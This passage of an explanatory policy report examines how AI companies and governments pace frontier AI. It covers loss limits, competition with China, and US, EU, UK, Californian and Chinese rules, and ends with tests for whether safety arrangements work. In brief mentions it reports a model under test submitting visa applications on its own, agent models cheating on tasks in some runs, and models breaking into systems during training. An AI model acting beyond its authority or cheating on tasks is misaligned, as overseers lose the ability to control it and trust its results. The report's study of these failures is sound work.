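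Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December and published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But he thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete pacing system would have to make up for them. He stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, when models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as safe assistants.

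Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because their models can split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. The first treats the word as one token, so its loss is 1.39. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its loss per token is 0.69, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are. The companies could largely solve this by measuring loss per character on the same texts.

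*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises two other problems. One is that a company could cheat by training a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model's perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would appear extremely weak. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but a company might find subtler ones, or have a good reason for a change that also makes its loss look worse. Someone would need to inspect the company's training data and methods, and Pachocki didn't say who.

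The second problem is stored-up progress, often called an overhang. Researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit stopped their company from using them in pretraining. If the company broke the limit, or everyone agreed to raise it, its models could improve very quickly. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. The three would therefore also like to limit research on pretraining methods, though this would be harder to check than a finished model's loss.

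They still favour a limit on loss, even without those additions. A temporary delay gives people more time to prepare, and developers could relax the limit gradually to avoid a sudden jump. They also think companies could add rules on later training once they had agreed on a first standard. They mainly doubt whether a limit on pretraining would be enough by itself, because further training might already be able to turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers.

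### Does a careful leader raise everyone's standards?

The argument for a race to the top is that a careful company might lead the others by example, even if companies can't yet agree on limits. Amodei's argument starts from the belief that many companies and countries will build powerful AI, and that the danger depends on how they do it. A company near the front can publish safety methods for others to use, attract staff who then press its rivals to match its practices, and give the public a better account of the risks. If these effects reduce the danger more than the company's own progress adds to it, the world is safer with the company than without it. Amodei says a race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

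Some evidence suggests that practices spread between companies. Eleven other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. That month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, encouraged similar steps across the industry. A company can also set an example without being in the lead. OpenAI published its loss curve first, and Kaplan said he was responding in kind.

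But companies have copied each other's exceptions too. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival was careless, and in April 2025 OpenAI adopted a similar, though stricter, clause. Companies also give up much less by publishing a framework or a graph than by stopping training. A rival can promise recruits a new safety practice without falling behind, so Amodei's account of the job market doesn't settle whether restraint that requires a larger sacrifice spreads in the same way.

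Critics also say that Anthropic sped up the race it wanted to improve. Some people who spoke to its leaders in its early years understood that it would build advanced models for research but not release any that advanced the frontier. Anthropic never published such a promise, and in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on many standard tests. In the 2013 model, adding a third team raises the average risk from 67% to 75% if teams know each other's capabilities and µ and enmity are both 1. But that model gives every team the same preferences, while Anthropic's argument depends on its being more careful than the others.

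Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. The best-documented example is from 2022, when Anthropic kept the first Claude for research. The record as a whole is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how OpenAI and Google would have behaved without Anthropic.

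Mowshowitz supports better measures for pacing but thought Anthropic was slow to offer one. On 30 November he thanked OpenAI for publishing its loss curve despite the real disadvantage to itself. He complained that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but had not named a specific alternative. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve four days later, which answered part of the complaint.

The essay by Eli Lifland and his two co-authors suggests a limit to what Anthropic's own steps can achieve. A company that moves computing power from capability research to safety can move it back. If it waits before using a model, it has a more capable model ready when the wait ends. Anthropic can also move back the staff it moved in November. But their safety work in the meantime is still useful, and the company can keep some of them on it. The three similarly argue in defence of pacing that a temporary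 slowdown is harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevented.

### The China objection

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. In September 2026 President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He told reporters that "we're leading China by a lot, and we're going to keep it that way", as Condon reports. Amodei shares part of this worry and wants to keep American export controls on the chips needed to train powerful AI.

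In the race model, the objection is a claim about enmity. An official who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control of AI has an enmity of 1, and will accept a large risk of disaster to prevent that victory. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be bad but survivable should accept less risk. People can agree about the dangers of AI and still disagree about how fast to develop it, because they fear a Chinese victory to different degrees.

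The model also suggests a reply to Trump. A country that is far ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety and still be ahead. This works less well if the lead is small or uncertain, and Axios notes that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap. The follower also benefits from the leader's work, so if the leader slows down, the follower may slow a little too.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing makes the problem worse by encouraging programmers to loosen restraints, increasing secrecy and making it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. But the article also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, with several of the projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Although most were probably far from the frontier, an agreement between Washington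 and Beijing might eventually have to include others.

During Xi Jinping's visit in September, Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers and to coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. Amodei praised the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, though a hotline wouldn't limit what either country trains. He wants to go further if possible, but recognises that it would be hard to verify whether an authoritarian government was keeping an agreement.

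Much of the objection doesn't apply to Anthropic's six-week delay, because the delay is short and the company is spending part of it protecting its weights from thieves, who could include Chinese spies. The extra year or two Amodei hoped for would be much more open to the objection, and would probably require either a longer American lead or an agreement that both governments could verify.

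## What governments chose: speed, safety rules or both

Governments are in much the same position as frontier labs. They can regulate all companies at home but not those abroad, and they fear that a rival country will gain the economic growth and military strength AI may bring first. Between 2023 and 2025, several governments that had proposed strict rules loosened, vetoed or revoked them, often citing foreign competition. In 2026, a series of accidents led some to reconsider.

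### American promises and orders, 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to protect unreleased weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. That September, eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, made similar promises, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments themselves, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about its practices. President Joe Biden said new laws would also be necessary.

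On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act to require anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. No model was publicly known to have passed that threshold. Under the Act, anyone who wilfully withholds required information faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000. But the order set no standard that a model had to meet, so a company could report an alarming test result and still release the model.

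Donald Trump had campaigned against the order, saying it hindered innovation, and revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His AI Action Plan that July called winning the AI race a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

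By June 2026 models had become so good at hacking that Trump signed an order of his own. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that companies could give national security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models, but the agencies got no authority to block a launch. Officials instead used export controls when they moved to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration opposed licensing AI models, but it had stopped one from being sold before any safety law set out when it would do so.

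### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, were not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control the accord asks for:

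- Internal controls on what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. These should also stop models from breaking into computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that hears from the auditors and the internal teams.

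The 2023 promises focused on tests before release. The accord also covers training, when some of the summer's break-ins happened. Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

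Two weeks earlier, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups had told the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

The accord had no deadlines. Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC in charge of a task force to oversee it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, became a vice chair. The task force first acted in October, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility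 will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each would have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then too, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

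The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against, and each company will write its own standards. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. But having the FTC chairman on the task force may make the promises somewhat binding, because the FTC can investigate a company that falsely claims to have been audited.

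### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What a developer would have to do | Who would test the models |
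|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Meet safety standards set by the government, or face civil penalties | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Undergo evaluation, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

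The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for harm when their models take unintended actions against other people. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Schiff's office called its bill "commonsense regulations" for the most dangerous AI in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

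The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of AI development. It would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models improve or how much computing power goes into them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this to ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit would apply to all American labs at once, so none would have to trust its rivals to hold back, and they wouldn't need an agreement that might break antitrust law. But most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after it passed, and Amodei had warned in September of serious danger within 6 to 12 months. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model, however, would start almost immediately.

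None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a change from earlier in the year. A draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have blocked state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors of the first FRONTIER Act still wanted uniform national standards when they introduced it in July, to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. A White House proposal would also override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). A Senate draft in September would have given AI firms a legal duty of care and the government power to block models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according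 to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

A single federal rule is easier to follow than 50 state ones, but Congress could replace a strong state law with a weak federal one, or with nothing. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto any bill they pass.

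### California's two attempts

In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

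Supporters of the bill included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. They argued that it mostly required the labs to run safety tests they had already promised. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and said Congress should deal with national security risks. Scott Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, so a company couldn't escape it by moving. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that it would punish developers of open models for what other people did with them. Legislators partly addressed this objection by making anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a model responsible for the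 new version. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself, much as they regulate what people build with electric motors.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener, and said it protected communities while letting the industry thrive.

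| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban; the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year | Dropped; the largest developers must say how far they used outside evaluators |
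| Cloud companies | Must check the identity of customers who buy enough computing power to train such a model | Dropped |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat, if the violation did harm or was about to | $1 million per violation |

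If training a model used $1 billion of computing power, a first offence under SB 1047 could have cost its developer $100 million. The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. SB 53 is also narrower than SB 1047, even though Newsom's complaint about smaller models was a reason for a broader law. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold despite his objection to judging models by size, and it applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

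The most important loss was the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. SB 53 can punish a company for breaking its own safety framework, but the company writes the framework and can change it by publishing the new version with its reasons. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. The law still helps because regulators, journalists and employees can now compare what a company does with what it said it would do, and a company that hides a serious incident breaks the law.

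### Europe postpones its strictest duties

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its high-risk category includes systems used to choose job applicants, mark exams, assess loan applications or help the police. Companies that sell such systems must assess the risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

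These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Commission gave two reasons for the delay. The first was that preparations were behind: the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. The second was competitiveness. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a report for the Commission that complex regulation was holding back European technology companies. The next summer, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay.

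The practical reason for the delay is good, since a company can't follow a standard that nobody has finished. The competitive reason is weaker when applied to the race to build the most capable AI. Most high-risk duties fall on companies that sell products for hiring, lending or policing, and the amendment didn't postpone the separate safety duties for makers of the most powerful general models. Much of the harm from the delay will fall on people whom hiring programs wrongly reject.

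### From Bletchley to Paris, and back to control

In November 2023 Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, the European Union and 26 other countries signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration put no duties on companies. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said Britain would not rush to regulate a technology it didn't yet fully understand, but he set up a government institute to test models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

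France renamed the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security, so its refusal wasn't simply a choice of speed. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

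Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to pass binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but by late 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham indicated he wanted international principles before a British law.

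Reaching an international agreement first would spare British companies from rules that their foreign rivals don't have to follow. But the United States and China both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so Britain could wait a long time for an agreement, or get a very general one. The part about incidents may be the easiest to agree on, since Trump and Xi Jinping had already agreed in September to share information about AI dangers.

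### China loosens its draft

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. Chinese companies and academics objected that some of the requirements were impossible to meet. The regulator issued the final version jointly with economic and science ministries in July, and it took effect on 15 August.

| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
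|---|---|---|
| Scope | Included research and development of products for the public | Exempts research and development if the public can't use the service |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve it |
| A model's answers | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make them more accurate |
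| Forbidden answers | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Act promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Users | Must give their real identity | Dropped |
| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if no other law applied | Dropped; existing laws apply, and officials can order a service to stop |

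Some of the draft's rules had to change because they were impossible to follow, as a language model can't guarantee true answers. Other changes were made by choice, to favour growth. Under the final text, officials are to give equal weight to development and security, and to encourage innovation.

The regulator kept the rules that mattered most to the Communist Party. Services must still uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content calling for the overthrow of the state. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and in these rules it refers largely to political control. China therefore strictly limited what chatbots could tell the public, while giving companies more freedom to build capable models.

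### Do safety rules cost a country its lead?

Officials have often assumed that safety rules slow AI development, but the evidence is thin, and some of it consists of forecasts. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, predicted that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the European Commission's cost study replied that the think tank had treated their worst case as typical.

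The first duties under the AI Act began in February 2025, so they can't have caused Europe's earlier lag in AI, though Europe is also a common example of a place that regulated AI and fell behind. Stanford's *AI Index* counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. Investors may have stayed away from Europe because they expected strict rules, but it also had less venture capital and fewer large technology companies.

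Companies have sometimes delayed products in Europe or not released them there. In 2024 Meta withheld an image-capable model from the European Union, complaining that regulation there was unpredictable. Its main difficulty was with data protection law. Cases like this show that rules can keep the public from using a product, which is different from preventing a country from building one.

The best evidence that regulation can discourage innovation comes from that same data protection law, the GDPR of 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. But the GDPR applies to huge numbers of small developers, while frontier AI rules are usually much narrower. SB 53 puts its main duties on a few companies that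 can easily afford to write reports.

China's experience counts against the strong form of the claim. In January 2025, well over a year after China's rules took effect, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. By 2026 the best models that anyone could download were Chinese. But the final rules exempted research, so this doesn't show what the April draft would have done. California also kept its lead through the first year of SB 53, but that law is too light to be a good test of how SB 1047 would have affected the state's lead.

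Better evidence would come from comparing similar companies on either side of a legal threshold. If a rule is burdensome, we would expect developers to keep their training runs just below 10²⁶ operations, or researchers and investment to move to places where the rule doesn't apply. Economists could also compare the dates when a company releases the same model in different countries. They would need to separate delays caused by the law from delays caused by tests the company would have run anyway.

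The length of a delay also matters. If the government made the 30-day review of June 2026 compulsory, and companies did nothing else to prepare for launch in the meantime, each new model would lose roughly a quarter of its four-month lead over open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. If companies ran the review alongside their own tests, it might add almost no delay. Some rules could even protect a lead. A country that required better security against the theft of model weights might end up further ahead than one that let its companies hurry.

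## How to tell whether an arrangement worked

Finding out whether a safety arrangement did anything is often harder than estimating what it cost. A company may go years without needing its board or stopping rule, and a company with neither may also go years without an accident. Five questions can help separate arrangements that changed what people did from those that only described what they already wanted to do. The questions work best when applied to a particular decision, such as a launch.

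### Did it ever change a decision at real cost?

Look for something the company would otherwise have done, and for the revenue, time, staff or lead it lost by not doing it. Georgetown University's research centre CSET explained why cost matters in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the paper co-written by Helen Toner that Sam Altman objected to. Anyone can say they care about safety, so a statement is more credible if the speaker will pay a price for going back on it. The paper describes four kinds of cost:

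- Companies and governments tie their hands with public promises that would be embarrassing to break.
- They sink costs at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- They pay in instalments, for example by accepting regular checks on how they use AI chips.
- They pay up front but may earn the money back, as when they invest in models that people can interpret more easily.

A company may prefer the embarrassment of breaking a public promise to delaying its work to keep it, so the promise is weak evidence until keeping it requires a serious sacrifice. Amazon's moratorium on police facial recognition has lasted since 2020, but Amazon gave up very little revenue for it. An arrangement that has never faced a decision that required such a sacrifice, like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, hasn't failed, but nobody knows whether it works.

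### Could the people it bound rewrite it alone?

A rule that nobody can change will soon be out of date, so it matters who else has to agree to a change. Companies can mostly revise their safety frameworks by themselves. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, matching each older commitment with its newer counterpart. Of 306 commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to a less prominent or non-binding place. But the companies also added 173 commitments.

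A weaker commitment isn't always worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company may have learned that its original promise was badly calibrated, or may have changed only the public text and not its practice. But outsiders can't tell whether the company has learned something or is backsliding unless it gives its reasons.

### Did the people in charge of it get the information they needed?

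Reviewers can object to a launch only if they hear about it in time, and they must hear about it from someone other than the executives who want it. An arrangement therefore needs a way for bad news to reach reviewers even when the chief executive would prefer that it didn't. OpenAI's directors had no reliable way to get such news in 2023. DeepMind's health reviewers had a better way, because they could question staff and commission audits.

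Information can also arrive too late. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Testing this late can still stop a public release, but it can't prevent harm inside the company during that period.

### Did it survive a rival's next move?

A promise that is easy to keep while a company is ahead may become hard to keep once a competitor overtakes it. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some had made theirs depend on what competitors did. If every company's promise has such a condition, one careless company can loosen the rules for all of them.

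A company can also keep a promise that no longer has any effect, as Anthropic did with its two limits on military use of Claude after the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's rivals.

### Could outsiders check?

Outsiders need to check both what a company promised and what it did, and even the promises are difficult to check. Zhu also examined whether readers could learn what had changed from the changelogs and announcements that companies published with their revisions. For 64% of the changes, companies did not explain exactly what was different, including 30% that they didn't mention at all. Companies were less likely to identify weakened commitments than strengthened ones.

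Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as AI research accelerating to about twice its 2020–2024 rate. It later removed the number in a revision that it said had "sharpened" its thresholds. Anthropic published marked-up copies of several smaller revisions, but not of the one that removed its general promise to pause.

Zhu doesn't claim companies hid these changes on purpose. The percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because Claude models did much of the classification and no second person checked it independently.

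A company's conduct is harder to check than what it puts in writing. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), only the companies can see records of how people use their models, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust the models, and the results of internal tests. Companies can give outside reviewers some of this, as Anthropic did with METR, but they still choose what the reviewers may publish.

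### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

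The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores average 17%.) The next lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

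These scores measure how much a company has told the public about keeping its promises, not how safe it is. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero. OpenAI earned the top score for a period that includes 2024, when it gave testers a week to test GPT-4o and closed its Superalignment team. Some points were also easy to get. All 16 companies got one for describing what their models can do, which they would do anyway to sell them. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that made neither passed automatically.

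EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, made a similar complaint about the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired Wang and colleagues' method. GPT-4 got half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics" in that index, although OpenAI had revealed nothing substantial about how it made the model.

A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they have done and whether they would have done it anyway.

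### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it sent each company a survey and gathered evidence, including press reports and tests of the models, on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew about and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades. "Existential safety" in the table means a company's preparations for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

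| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
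| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks, and that several of the graders share its concerns. This might explain why all the grades are low, but it explains less convincingly why Anthropic is so far ahead of xAI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but Mistral could still have published a safety framework and had not.

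The institute admits it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between editions, but the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean a company became less careful.

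Testers can measure what models do instead of relying on companies' documents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents. Gray Swan, the security company behind the tracker, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on tasks in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. OpenAI did better than Anthropic on this test but worse in the index. However, we can't tell from a model's good behavior which of its maker's arrangements, if any, caused it.

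### Ethics suppression

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, asked whether the people who review ethics at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft can influence decisions. "Ethics suppression" is Frimpong's term for what happens when a company has formal ethical oversight but the reviewers have little effect on what it builds and releases. It differs from ethics washing because a company can suppress ethics even if it sincerely believes in its principles. Frimpong describes five mechanisms:

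- Reviewers can raise concerns but can't delay or change a launch.
- Faster development leaves them too little time.
- Managers put speed and market position first.
- Several departments share responsibility, so it is unclear who is accountable.
- The company publicises its ethical commitments but gives the people responsible for them little authority.

The last of these is close to the definition of ethics suppression, so it doesn't explain much. The others are more useful because they need different remedies. For example, a minimum review period won't help reviewers who have no power to stop a launch.

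Frimpong used only public documents and press reports, analysed them alone and interviewed nobody. Frimpong chose the four companies partly because they had had public controversies over ethics or governance, so the study was likely to find ethics suppression and can't show how common it is. It also can't show that competition was the cause, because it didn't include a similar company under less competitive pressure.

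### Why these cases are easy to misjudge

Failures leave more evidence than successes, and choosing cases by their controversies makes this imbalance worse. Federal investigators reconstructed Uber's crash second by second, but when a manager cancels a bad launch, outsiders may never hear of it. Companies also publicise restraint that makes them look good, which distorts the record in the other direction. Companies could give a fairer picture by publishing how many launches their reviewers examined, delayed or changed each year.

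Nobody can observe what would have happened without the arrangement. Anthropic may have slowed the race by holding back Claude in 2022, or it may only have left the market to ChatGPT. Sometimes another event provides a rough comparison, as the Brown University students' model did for GPT-2.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people thought worse of a surgeon's decision to operate if they learned the patient had died, even though the surgeon had known the same odds in either case. GPT-4o caused no known catastrophe, but that doesn't mean a week of testing was enough. A precaution against an unlikely disaster can be sensible even if the disaster never happens.

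Most people who describe these cases have something to gain. Companies want customers and light regulation, litigants want to win, and former staff may have a grievance or a new project to promote. Even independent testers can have ties to the companies they test. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, co-founded Gray Swan, whose tracker ranked OpenAI's model best. The result may well be right, but it would be more convincing if an unconnected group reproduced it. Statements against the speaker's interest, such as Jacob Coxon's admission that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, deserve more weight.

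### The questions applied to three cases

| Question | OpenAI's board in 2023 | GPT-2's staged release | Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it change a decision at real cost? | Briefly. The board dismissed Altman, who was back within days | Yes, but the cost was small. OpenAI held back the full model for nine months | Partly. Anthropic built stronger safeguards but never had to pause |
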